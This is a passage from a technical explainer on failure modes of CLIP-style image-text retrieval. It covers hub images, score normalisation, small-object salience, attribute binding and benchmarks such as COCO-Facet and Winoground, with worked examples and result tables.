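Newer models have hubs too. *MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal et al., 2026) tested SigLIP 2 on cluttered COCO photographs with captions that each name one small object. The skewness was 2.35, and the most frequent image appeared in 212 top-ten lists, compared with about 25 if all images appeared equally often. On the ordinary COCO test set, *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya et al., 2024) found that the most common natural hub ranked first for 102 of 25,000 captions. Each image has only five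 captions of its own, so at least 97 of those results were wrong by COCO's labels. But the 102 captions are only 0.4% of the total, so no single image does much harm.

The combined effect of many hubs is larger. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) defined hubs as the 5% of images that appeared most often in top-ten results. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO, 41% of text-to-image misses landed on hubs, and the median over 21 CLIP models was 28%. If misses were spread evenly over the images, about 5% would land on hubs, so images that score well for many queries do displace correct ones. This is better evidence for the complaint about generic images than the score-distribution test, though in a typical model about 70% of misses land on images that aren't hubs.

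Some hubs are also relevant to many of the queries that retrieve them. Lin and colleagues call these good hubs and the others bad hubs. COCO's labels don't always separate the two, because they count only one photo per caption as correct. ECCV Caption lists 8.5 times as many correct images, so some of the hubs counted as misses under COCO's labels may have been correct.

Hubs may lie near a mean direction, so Alomari and colleagues tested the effect of removing it in 24 CLIP models. Removing two directions that line up with the mean and with the separation between images and text hurt every model, lowering the sum of six recall scores (out of 600) by 48.6 points on average. Shrinking the same two directions by 10% instead raised the sum by 7.8 points. So these directions carry information that retrieval needs, but CLIP gives them slightly too much weight. The full method shrinks a quarter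 of all directions, chosen by comparing correct pairs with high-scoring wrong ones. It raised text-to-image recall@1 by 2.8 points on average and cut the median share of misses on hubs from 28% to 19%.

### Discounting hubs with a bank of queries

An older remedy leaves the model alone and corrects its scores. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, use a bank of other queries to find out how readily each image matches things in general. One version, the inverted softmax, which they took from work on word translation, computes

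η(t, v) = exp(β s(t, v)) / [ exp(β s(b₁, v)) + … + exp(β s(b_N, v)) ]

where b₁ to b_N are the queries in the bank and β sets how strongly differences in score count. An image that scores highly for the whole bank has a large denominator and drops down the list.

In this example with invented scores, the query is "a child playing soccer" and the three images show a group of children on a sunny lawn, the adults' league match, and the girl dribbling between parked cars. The bank contains "a sunny day in the park", "children at a party" and "a dog chasing a stick", and β is 20.

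| Image | Score for the query | Scores for the bank | Denominator | Normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children on a lawn | 0.30 | 0.30, 0.27, 0.26 | 806 | 0.50 |
| Adults' match | 0.29 | 0.19, 0.16, 0.18 | 106 | 3.12 |
| Girl dribbling a ball | 0.28 | 0.18, 0.19, 0.16 | 106 | 2.56 |

Ranked by cosine, the picture of children on the lawn comes first. After normalisation it comes last, because it scored nearly as well for the three unrelated queries. Taking logarithms shows that the method subtracts a penalty from each image's cosine, here 0.10 more for the lawn picture than for the other two. The penalty doesn't depend on the query, so a search engine can compute it once per image and store it.

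The adults' match is wrong for this query but still ranks above the girl, because it isn't a hub and its discount is no larger than hers. A bigger bank might contain "men playing soccer". If the adults' match scored 0.31 for that query and the girl 0.26, their denominators would become 599 and 287. The girl would then rank above the adults for the original query, by 0.94 to 0.55, and the adults would stay ahead for "men playing soccer". But this works only because the adults' lead in the original scores was smaller for the first query (0.01) than for the second (0.05). If the encoders didn't distinguish "child" from "men", the gap would be the same for both queries, and a fixed discount per image would produce the wrong ranking for one of them.

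Errors of this kind are common. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on 13,244 synthetic images, each with three coloured shapes. CLIP ranked the right image first at most 3.5% of the time and systematically made mistakes such as taking a pentagon for a hexagon. They note that in many failed searches the correct item is among the nearby candidates but in the wrong position.

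The gains from discounting hubs are modest but fairly consistent. Alquwayfili and colleagues used a related method, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

CSLS(t, v) = 2 s(t, v) − r(t) − r(v)

Here r(t) is the mean of the query's ten highest scores over the images, and r(v) is the mean of the image's ten highest scores over the queries. With SigLIP 2 on the cluttered COCO photographs, CSLS raised recall@1 by 3.2 points. It also reduced the skewness from 2.35 to 1.80, so much of the hubness remained. In a separate comparison, computing r(v) from a bank of different queries worked nearly as well as using the test queries (2.65 points against 2.80).

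The bank has to resemble the real queries. Alomari and colleagues compared banks on eight CLIP models, again using the sum of six recall scores. On COCO, querybank normalisation gained 16.7 points with a bank of COCO captions but lost 1.5 with captions from Flickr30k. Bogolin and colleagues had seen similar losses and proposed normalising only when the image that ranks first for the query is also a top result for some query in the bank. Alquwayfili and colleagues found that the method's default β of 20, the value in the worked example, made results with SigLIP 2 collapse, because real scores vary much less than the method assumes.

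Lower skewness doesn't guarantee better search, either. *Balance Act* (2023) finds that the two usually go together, but it reports an exception in video search. It cautions against judging a system by its hubness alone. Discounting can also push down good hubs. Lin and colleagues try to avoid this by fine-tuning the model to bring good hubs closer and push bad ones away. In text-to-video search, their model's skewness was 3.20, compared with 5.97 for a similar model with ordinary contrastive training.

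### Low contrast, incomparable queries and wrong order

Discussions of CLIP's scores often run together three problems that have different consequences.

*Low contrast* means that right and wrong images get similar scores. Small gaps between scores do not harm a ranked list by themselves, because only the order matters, but they make it easier for another error to reverse that order.

The term a(t) produces *scores that aren't comparable across queries*, since some queries score higher than others with all images. Suppose that for "a girl dribbling a ball between parked cars" the correct image scores 0.31 and the best wrong one 0.24, while for "an office corridor" the scores are 0.19 and 0.15. The correct image ranks first for both queries, but any single threshold low enough to accept the correct corridor image also accepts the wrong street scene.

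A search goes wrong when images are ranked in the wrong order within a single query. The error can come from an image's general advantage b(v), which discounting hubs can reduce, or from the term m(t, v), when the encoders score that particular text-image pair incorrectly.

The accuracy of 0.65 in the test by Mortaheb and colleagues combines all three. In principle, a model could rank every list perfectly and still score no higher than 0.65 with a single threshold for all of them.

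For a given query, CSLS subtracts the same r(t) from every image's score, which leaves the order of the results unchanged and only makes scores from different queries easier to compare. Subtracting r(v), which differs between images, moves hubs down the ranking.

### Thresholds and queries with no match

Ordinary nearest-neighbour search always returns something, even if the gallery contains nothing relevant, so a system that should sometimes return nothing needs a cut-off to decide whether a result is good enough to show. Low contrast between scores matters here, as does the fact that scores from different queries aren't comparable.

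A cut-off chosen for one model can fail on another. The best one for CLIP in the test above was about 0.2, but in the SigLIP 2 tests by Alquwayfili and colleagues, the average cosine between a photo and its correct caption was 0.139. A cut-off of 0.2 would reject most of those correct pairs. Lowering it to accept them could also let in wrong images, since the five in the earlier traffic-light example, also from a SigLIP 2 model, scored around 0.15. Mortaheb and colleagues report that CLIP's scores between two texts fall in a different range from its scores between a text and an image, so a collection that holds both texts and images needs a separate cut-off for each.

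Yu and colleagues tested a related decision, whether an image belongs to a known collection. They used COCO photographs as the collection and OpenImages pictures without the COCO categories as outsiders. They set each method's threshold to accept 95% of the COCO images. MCM, which scores an image by its best match among a list of category names, also accepted 84.5% of the outsiders, while the mixture model accepted 48.0%. The task differs from deciding whether a query has a match, but it shows how many outsiders a system can accept when scores overlap and it must accept nearly everything that belongs.

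Correcting for the query is of limited help because it removes the difference in score level between easy and hard queries, which is part of the evidence that an image matches. Suppose the ten best images for one query all score 0.30 because all ten are correct, and the ten best for another all score 0.18 because none is. Subtracting the mean of the top ten, as CSLS does, gives all twenty images a score of zero.

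Mortaheb and colleagues instead apply thresholds to the scores from their trained relevance model, on a shortlist of images that CLIP has retrieved. Their procedure drops images that score below 0.3 and keeps those above 0.75. Of the images in between, it keeps those above their median, and it returns at most k images. Unlike a fixed top k, it can return fewer than k images, or none. But the model's best accuracy was about 88%. If it made errors on false matches at that rate, the procedure would still let through two or three images, on average, from a shortlist of 20 with no correct image.

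## The main subject of an image and the detail the query asks for

Hubs account for only some of the wrong results. A correct image can also rank low because what the user is searching for takes up little of the picture. In *Highlighting What Matters*, Li, Gao and Du (2025) describe a search for a photo with a car. The correct photo has a car in the background, and the models they examined ranked photos of a motorcycle or a train above the correct one.

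### Salience

The salience of a part of an image is the share of the embedding that it accounts for. Suppose an encoder's output is the sum of one vector for each part of the image, p₁ to p_n, and these vectors are at right angles to one another. Their squared lengths then add up, and the salience of part k is

salience(k) = |p_k|² / ( |p₁|² + … + |p_n|² )

If a query points in the same direction as part k, its cosine with the image is the square root of that part's salience.

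Suppose an embedding space has one dimension for vehicles in general, one for what sets cars apart and one for everything else. The query "a car" is (0.8, 0.6, 0). In a photo of a street café with a car in the background, the car contributes (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the rest of the scene contributes (0, 0, 2). The car's salience is 1/5, so the photo scores √0.2, or 0.45. A close-up of a motorcycle, with vector (3, 0, 1), contains no car but scores 0.76 because motorcycles are vehicles too. The café photo would rank higher only if the car's salience were above 58%.

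Crowded images score lower for the same reason. With n equally strong parts, a query for any one of them scores 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four parts and 0.35 for eight. Real encoders don't add up parts this neatly, but *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports the same trend in CLIP. The more objects an image contains, the farther its embedding lies from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the image is about as close to those labels as an image of random noise is.

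### COCO-Facet

Li, Gao and Du built COCO-Facet, a benchmark of 9,112 queries that each ask for a single attribute, such as "Find me an everyday image that shows the scene of the beach." The queries are of eight types, and each has its own gallery of 100 COCO photographs. One photo is correct and the other 99 have a conflicting attribute, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. The researchers took the labels from existing COCO annotations and checked them by hand. For queries about the number of people, the count in every wrong photo differs from the count in the right one by at least three.

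They tested 12 models, five of them built on multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which also take images as input. The table gives recall@1 in per cent for CLIP, SigLIP 2 and the best of the five, MMRet-MLLM-S2.

| Query type | Queries | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP 2 So400m | MMRet-MLLM-S2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary COCO captions, for comparison | | 81.0 | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| All of COCO-Facet | 9,112 | 33.7 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
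| Animals | 763 | 91.5 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
| Scenes | 172 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 72.1 |
| Objects | 3,849 | 54.0 | 66.2 | 76.0 |
| Number of people | 570 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 29.8 |
| Materials | 1,128 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| Time of day | 760 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Weather | 694 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Gestures | 1,176 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 24.1 |

The overall averages depend on the mix of queries, and 42% of them are about objects. If all eight types counted equally, CLIP's average would be 27.9%. Phrasing also affects the scores for some types. When the queries began with "A photo" instead of "Find me an everyday image", CLIP's score on queries about the number of people rose from 3.5% to 8.4%, though its overall average barely changed.

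Even with a recall@1 of 3.5%, CLIP's scores may reflect the number of people to some extent. If the scores of right and wrong photos follow bell curves of equal width, 3.5% against 99 wrong photos corresponds to an AUC of about 65%, which is better than chance but far too weak to put the right photo first reliably.

Low salience can't explain all of these failures. Time of day and weather are usually properties of the whole photo, so a large main subject doesn't crowd them out the way a motorcycle crowds out a car. Li, Gao and Du suggest reporting bias as one cause, since people rarely mention that a photo was taken in daylight. The queries about objects are closer to the car example, and CLIP finds the right photo for them about half the time.

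### Object size

In controlled experiments, the embedding of a scene most often matches its largest object. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, rendered scenes of everyday objects in which one object was larger than the others, and compared each scene's embedding with embeddings of single-object pictures. With four objects, each would be the closest match 25% of the time if all were treated equally. The largest was the closest match 65% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP, 78% for SigLIP and 85% for a CLIP model trained on LAION. When they compared COCO photographs with object names instead, the largest object was the closest match 51% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP and 47% for SigLIP.

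Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the Vision Transformer's design. The encoder summarizes an image by giving its patches different weights, called attention, and a larger object covers more patches. In 8,000 scenes with one large and two small objects, the large one received more attention. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) found that CLIP barely locates a person in a photograph when a motorcycle, plane or bus dominates the picture.

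Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SORCE*, measured the effect on text search using 1,023 cluttered photographs. For each one, they described a single inconspicuous object, which usually filled less than a tenth of the frame. They ran the same queries on the full photographs and on crops that kept the object but covered only about a quarter or a ninth of the photograph. CLIP ViT-L ranked the right image first for 19.5% of queries on the full photographs, 36.5% on the larger crops and 47.8% on the smaller ones. EVA-02-CLIP 5B, a much larger CLIP-style model, scored 23.0% on the full photographs and 64.8% on the smaller crops, so its lead over ViT-L was 17 points on the smaller crops but only 3.5 on the full photographs.

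However, cropping both makes the object fill more of the frame and puts more of the encoder's input pixels on it. Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Beyond Resolution*, using image-to-image search on 3,021 objects rendered on a plain background at five camera distances. The task was to find the same object at a different distance. They then repeated the search with both images cropped tightly, so that the object filled the frame in each and the images differed only in sharpness. Cropping removed at least 80% of the failures for nine of the 12 encoders, but 59% for CLIP and 44% for SigLIP 2, so these two models also lose a good deal of accuracy to low resolution.

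An object's size relative to the image can change the embedding even when no other object competes with it. Meivar and colleagues pasted the same pixels onto larger and larger grey canvases and embedded the results with DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone. When the object filled one canvas and a thirty-sixth of the other, the largest difference they compared, the two embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.77.

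### Order of mention

Some parts of a query also affect its embedding more than others. Abbasi and colleagues embedded captions that listed four objects and found the closest single-object caption to each. With OpenAI's CLIP, that caption named the first object 50% of the time and the last object 7% of the time. Two encoders trained only on text matched the last object most often.

CLIP's text encoder may favor the first object mentioned because people tend to name the largest object early, as captions usually did in a sample of 200,000 LAION image-caption pairs. Since the image encoder gives the largest object more weight, contrastive training would teach the text encoder to give more weight to the first words. The preference for the first object also grew as a CLIP model was trained on more data, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

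The two biases can determine whether a model picks the right caption for an image. Abbasi and colleagues had models choose between a correct caption and one that named an object missing from the image. On rendered scenes, OpenAI's CLIP was right 99.6% of the time when the correct caption began with the largest object and the wrong one began with the missing object. When those objects came last in their captions, it was right 52.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. On COCO photographs, the figures were 63.5% and 26.4%.

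*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found a related effect. Putting copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of detailed captions lowered retrieval scores for CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, even though the copies add no information. A searcher who wants the car would therefore probably get better results with "a car behind a motorcycle" than with "a motorcycle with a car behind it".

### Missing or outweighed

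When a detail has little effect on the score, the encoder may have left it out of the vector, or other content in the vector may outweigh it. The toy example suggests a way to tell which. Setting the third dimension to zero turns the café photo into (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the motorcycle into (3, 0, 0). After rescaling to length one, they score 1.00 and 0.80, so the café photo ranks first. If the encoder had left out the car, the café photo would have been (0, 0, 2), and the same step would have left only zeros. However, rescaling would also raise the score of a photo with only a faint trace of a car, such as (0.04, 0.03, 2), to 1.00.

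*CLAY* (Lim, Lee et al., 2026) does something similar with real embeddings. The query is an image, and the task is to find other images that match it on a given condition, such as colour. A language model writes a list of phrases relevant to the condition, and the text encoder embeds them. A singular value decomposition finds the 50 directions that best capture how the phrases differ. CLAY rotates the image vectors to line up with the text, keeps only their components along those directions and compares the results by cosine similarity.

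On rendered shapes, CLAY raised a ViT-B CLIP model's mean average precision from 19.9 to 67.9 for colour, but only from 13.9 to 21.8 for the number of objects and from 18.1 to 22.2 for texture. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when correct images are near the top of the list. The large gain for colour shows that the vectors contained information about it, but other content outweighed it. Number and texture seem to be mostly missing, or stored in a form that directions taken from text don't pick up.

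Small objects appear to be partly missing from CLIP's image embeddings. Abbasi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to name the objects in rendered two-object scenes from the image embedding. Such a classifier can weight each dimension as needed, so it should recover an object that is present in the embedding but outweighed. On embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14, it named the large object 99.8% of the time and the small one 41% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for guessing among the 72 kinds of object. An older study, *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024), found less loss. Its classifiers identified every object that a model's caption of the image mentioned, and 87% of those the caption left out.

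### Image vectors computed with a prompt

An MLLM-based embedder can take a question along with the image, which CLIP's image encoder can't. Li, Gao and Du had GPT-4o write one question for each query type, such as "How many people are present in this image?" They then used VLM2Vec to embed each photo together with the question. The table gives recall@5 in per cent. Its last column shows an approximation that takes less computation, explained below.

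| Query type | No question | With the question | Approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of COCO-Facet | 58.9 | 75.5 | 67.0 |
| Animals | 99.3 | 98.7 | 84.6 |
| Scenes | 90.7 | 95.9 | 91.9 |
| Objects | 90.7 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
| Number of people | 36.6 | 92.1 | 73.7 |
| Materials | 18.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
| Time of day | 12.9 | 82.4 | 71.5 |
| Weather | 19.2 | 36.5 | 28.4 |
| Gestures | 27.1 | 39.3 | 38.1 |

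Recall@1 rose from 44.5% to 53.4% overall but fell from 95.5% to 90.7% for animals. Results depended heavily on the question's wording. For time of day, a question written by a person gave a recall@1 of 43.6%, compared with 18.4% for GPT-4o's. The same questions also improved results for three other embedders, but slightly lowered recall@1 for a fourth, MM-Embed.

The drawback is that if the question depends on the query, the system has to run the MLLM again on every image, as with cross-attention models. Li, Gao and Du tested two ways to avoid this. One is to compute vectors in advance for each question users are likely to need, which for COCO-Facet means eight vectors per photo. At search time, GPT-4o chose the right question for 88% of queries, and recall@5 was 73.7%.

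The other runs the MLLM with the question on only 100 sampled images and estimates the rest. Let aᵢ be the ordinary vector of sampled image i and bᵢ its vector with the question. An image with ordinary vector a then gets this score for the query q:

score = (a · a₁)(b₁ · q) + … + (a · a₁₀₀)(b₁₀₀ · q)

An image scores high if it resembles sampled images whose prompted vectors match the query. This approximation lowered recall@1 from 44.5% to 42.5% but raised recall@5 to 67.0%. It uses only the ordinary vectors of images outside the sample, yet it raised recall@5 for time of day from 12.9% to 71.5%. VLM2Vec's ordinary vectors must therefore already contain much of the information that separates day from night, but the plain cosine gives that information too little weight.

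CLAY also takes little compute because it only transforms stored vectors. With 100 images in the gallery, CLAY took about 0.1 seconds per query to switch to a new condition, while Qwen3-VL-Embedding, an MLLM-based embedder, took 12.7 seconds because it had to process every image again. Qwen3-VL-Embedding was more accurate on most of the test sets.

### Reading an embedding back

In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) test how much information about a picture an embedding contains. They train a small language model to answer questions about a picture from its embedding alone. The 900 test questions cover natural images, text in photographs, and documents such as charts and receipts.

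With embeddings of the image alone, all seven models tested scored between 28% and 33%, including CLIP at 28.3% and SigLIP at 30.6%. A control run with a vector of zeros still scored 20%, because some answers can be guessed from the question. CLIP scored far higher on natural images (58%) than on text in photographs (13%) or documents (14%).

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding scored 33.2% when it embedded the image alone and 65.6% when it also received the question. A smaller model that was given the image itself scored 84.3%. The embedder can therefore extract many details that its general-purpose vector either omits or stores in a form that the small language model answering the questions can't decode. Some of the gain may come from the training, which used about 4.6 million examples with the question and 0.7 million without it. The size of the answering model matters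 less, since a model almost three times as large scored only about two points higher in a preliminary test.

A vector made for one question is of little use for another, so vectors prepared in advance help only with questions that somebody anticipated. In one example, the embedder received a chart of social media use with a question about Tumblr's percentage, but the answering model had to give Twitter's. It answered 10 instead of 44. Over the whole test, mismatched questions cut the score from 65.6% to 25.6%, below the 33.2% the same embedder reached with no question.

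## Attribute binding, word order and relations

An image can contain everything a query names and still fail to match it. For the query "an orange square and a blue triangle", a picture of a blue square and an orange triangle has both colours and both shapes, but in the wrong pairs. Attribute binding means matching each attribute to the right object.

Other queries depend on the role each object plays in a relation. "The horse eats the grass" and "the grass eats the horse" use the same words, and only the word order shows which one is eating.

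### Recognising the parts

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) separates two abilities that binding requires. A model recognises concepts if, for every image, every colour present scores higher than every absent colour, and likewise for shapes. It recognises objects if, for every image, every colour-shape combination present scores higher than every absent combination. For the picture of the orange square, recognising concepts requires scoring "orange" above "green", and recognising objects requires scoring "orange square" above "blue square".

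A bag-of-words model has the first ability but not the second. Its score for a caption might add up one term per concept:

s("orange square and blue triangle") = s(orange) + s(square) + s(blue) + s(triangle)

Swapping the colours in the caption leaves the same four terms, so both captions get the same score on every image. The same happens when the horse and the grass are swapped.

### Winoground

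Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, collected 400 examples by hand. Each has two captions, made of the same words in a different order, and one photograph for each caption. Write s(C, I) for a model's score for caption C and image I. With captions C₀ and C₁ and their images I₀ and I₁, an example counts towards the

- text score if s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)
- image score if s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀)
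- group score if all four inequalities hold.

Guessing gives 25% on both the text score and the image score. It gives 16.7% on the group score because both right pairs must outscore both wrong ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders of four scores. Only the image score resembles image search.

These invented scores show how the text and image scores can differ.

| Caption | Image of orange square, blue triangle | Image of blue square, orange triangle |
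| --- | --- | --- |
| "orange square and blue triangle" | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| "blue square and orange triangle" | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other, so the example counts towards the text score. But the first image scores higher than the second for both captions, so the example fails the image score, and a search for the blue square would return the wrong image.

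CLIP's text score was 30.75%, its image score 10.5% and its group score 8%. Crowd workers scored between 85% and 90% on all three. An image score so far below chance has a simple explanation in the geometry. With t₀ and t₁ for the caption embeddings and v₀ and v₁ for the image embeddings, the image score requires

t₀ · (v₀ − v₁) > 0 and t₁ · (v₀ − v₁) < 0.

If two captions have nearly the same embedding, the same image will usually score higher for both. Two photographs differ in many ways besides the arrangement of their objects, and any of these differences can raise one photograph's score for captions in general, as with hubs. Thrush and colleagues saw this most clearly in examples whose two photographs came from the same series, where most models had a group score of zero and CLIP's image score was also zero.

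### ARO, SugarCrepe and COLA

Winoground is small, and many of its examples also need world knowledge. For ARO, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built two much larger caption-choice tests from annotated photographs. One has 28,748 cases with swapped attributes, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". The other has 23,937 cases with swapped roles, such as the horse eating the grass against the grass eating the horse. Each image is cropped to the two objects, so neither is a tiny detail. BLIP did much better than CLIP on attributes (88%), but it still gave a probability of 81% to the grass eating the horse.

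A model can reject an awkward or nonsensical caption without looking at the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang et al., 2023) found that models with no access to the image could beat the best vision-language models on earlier tests. It therefore used language models to write fluent, sensible foils (incorrect captions). These replace something in the correct caption, add something to it or swap two parts of it. Only the swaps rearrange the caption without changing its content.

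*COLA* (2023) tests text-to-image retrieval directly. In its two-object test, the model must pick the right image for each of two captions, and the wrong image shows the same objects with their attributes swapped. The test uses the same scoring rule as Winoground's image score. For each of its 210 examples, a majority of ten crowd workers matched the captions and images correctly. A second test uses single-object queries, such as "square white plate", and a gallery in which every image matches at least one word of the query. CLIP's mean average precision on this test was 36.5 for one set of everyday photographs and 12.2 for another.

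The table gives early CLIP scores in per cent. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh measured the SugarCrepe scores in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*.

| Test | The model chooses | Guessing | CLIP | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winoground, image score | an image for each of two captions | 25 | 10.5 | 88.5 |
| COLA, two objects | an image for each of two captions | 25 | 21.4 | 83.9 |
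| Winoground, text score | a caption for each of two images | 25 | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| ARO, attributes | one of two captions | 50 | 62 | – |
| ARO, spatial relations | one of two captions | 50 | 56 | – |
| ARO, verbs | one of two captions | 50 | 61 | – |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | one of two captions | 50 | 80 | – |
| SugarCrepe, added | one of two captions | 50 | 73 | – |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | one of two captions | 50 | 62 | – |

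CLIP is above chance whenever it chooses between captions and below chance in both tests where it chooses between images.

### Newer models

SigLIP 2 has the same problem. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025) tested its largest version on examples in Winoground's format in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*. One set has 427 hand-checked examples with natural captions, and the others have 1,000 rendered scenes each, in which two objects swap colour, material or size, or two groups swap number. The last column gives the group score when the same model compares phrases from the caption with 270 overlapping crops of the image and averages the best matches.

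| What the captions swap | Text score | Image score | Group score | Group score with crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words in natural captions | 75.4 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 50.6 |
| Colour | 19.5 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 95.3 |
| Material | 15.5 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 90.2 |
| Size | 18.7 | 15.8 | 4.4 | 17.2 |
| Number | 21.7 | 14.9 | 4.9 | 18.8 |

With natural captions, SigLIP 2 matched both images to the right caption 75% of the time but matched both captions to the right image only 9% of the time. So in most of these examples its scores did distinguish the two arrangements, but one image scored higher for both captions. Subtracting each image's average score over the two captions would correct the ranking in every such case. In the invented table, the first image's scores would become 0.005 and −0.005, and the second's −0.005 and 0.005. But a search engine doesn't know the swapped caption, and averaging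 over a bank of other queries gives a much rougher estimate.

With rendered colours, SigLIP 2 also failed at choosing captions. The gain from cropping suggests that the trouble starts with the whole image. SigLIP 2 easily matches a crop showing only the red cube to "red cube", whereas splitting only the caption into phrases barely helped. Cropping did little for size, perhaps because the method enlarges every crop to the same input size, which hides how big the object was.

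MLLM-based embedders do somewhat better. *UniME*, from *Breaking the Modality Barrier* (2025), beat an 8-billion-parameter CLIP-style model on SugarCrepe's three measures by 4.2%, 0.6% and 6.6%. But *MLLMCLIP* (2026) reports that MLLMs do well on SugarCrepe when given the image and both captions as a multiple-choice question, while versions fine-tuned as embedders do substantially worse. It attributes the gap to the fine-tuning, but the test also differs, because an embedder has to encode the image before it receives either caption.

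Some of the MLLMs' lead on caption tests may come from language alone. In *An Examination of the Compositionality of Large Generative Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Li and Liang (2023) replaced the images in four older benchmarks with random noise. CLIP's accuracy fell to about chance, but the accuracy of LLaVA, an MLLM, hardly changed.

### Reading the colours from a single vector

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP's vectors lack information about which colour goes with which shape, or contain it in a form that cosine similarity can't use. They used three sets of rendered scenes with two objects each. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals in which the left one is always blue or grass-textured and the right one is always red or stone-textured. PUG:SPARE removes that regularity by giving 12 animals any of eight colours on either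 side.

When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and the same caption with the attributes swapped, its accuracy was 0.56 on CLEVR, 0.51 on PUG:SPAR and 0.50 on PUG:SPARE. Guessing would give 0.50 on all three.

Then they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the embeddings. The probe for cubes, for instance, computes a score for each colour c,

score(c) = w_c · v + b_c,

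where v is the image embedding and the weights w_c and b_c come from training on scenes that contain a cube. The colour with the highest score is its answer for the cube. Each object has its own probe, and there is a separate set for text embeddings. The test scenes used pairings of two coloured objects that did not occur in training.

| Scenes | Correct against swapped caption | Probe on image vector | Probe on text vector |
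| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these accuracies with guessing among all the colours, which is right 12% of the time on CLEVR. A harder and more informative baseline is a probe that can detect both colours in a scene but can't match them to the objects. It would be right half the time when the colours differ, and about 56% of the time on CLEVR, where both objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight. The reported accuracies are far above this baseline too.

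As a control, they reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them only to list the colours present, with no reward for linking colours to shapes. Probes on these bag-of-words encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text, so a probe can't simply extract the pairing from any long vector. Still, 0.85 is well above 0.56, so even an encoder trained this way kept much of the pairing in its text vectors. Uselis and colleagues later found that probes on untrained encoders with random weights could identify objects with an accuracy of 0.60 on text and 0.71 on images, so part of what a probe finds is a by-product of the architecture.

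A second experiment, which needed no probe per object, used a classifier to detect from the image vector whether a scene full of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. Every scene contained red objects and spheres, so the classifier had to detect the combination. Its accuracy stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's accuracy at choosing between two captions stayed at chance.

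### Why the cosine misses it

The image and text vectors can both record which color goes with which shape without this information affecting their cosine. As a toy example, suppose the first number in each vector represents the shared content (orange, blue, square, triangle), the image encoder records the pairing in the second number, and the text encoder records it in the third.

| | Orange square, blue triangle | Blue square, orange triangle |
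| --- | --- | --- |
| Image vector | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | (0.96, −0.28, 0) |
| Caption vector | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | (0.96, 0, −0.28) |

The pairing determines the sign of the second number in an image vector and of the third number in a caption vector. The dot product multiplies both of these numbers by zero, so all four image-caption pairs score 0.96 × 0.96, or 0.92. If a search engine first swapped the last two numbers of every caption vector, the right pairs would score 1.00 and the wrong ones 0.84.

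Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of probes trained on CLIP's image embeddings with those of probes trained on its text embeddings. The cosine similarity between them was 0.20 on CLEVR, 0.18 on PUG:SPAR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE, so the two encoders store which attribute belongs to which object along quite different directions.

### The linear repair

Swapping two numbers is one example of a linear map. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a general one, a matrix A that multiplies the text vector before the comparison:

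score = v · (A t)

The matrix A starts as the identity, which leaves CLIP's scores unchanged. Training uses CLIP's contrastive loss and adds swapped captions to each batch. For a CLIP model with 512 dimensions, A has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 151 million in the model. The stored image vectors don't change, so an existing search index would still work.

With the linear map, accuracy on the swapped captions rose to 0.95 on CLEVR, 0.97 on PUG:SPAR and 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. The cosine between the image and text probes' weights rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. So in these scenes the map is enough to make the information usable.

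The gains were smaller on real photographs. The table compares CLIP with three versions of the map and with NegCLIP, which was also trained on swapped captions, but by updating the whole model. CC3M is a collection of three million captioned web images.

| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | Map, trained on COCO | Map, trained on CC3M | Map, no swapped captions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARO, attributes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
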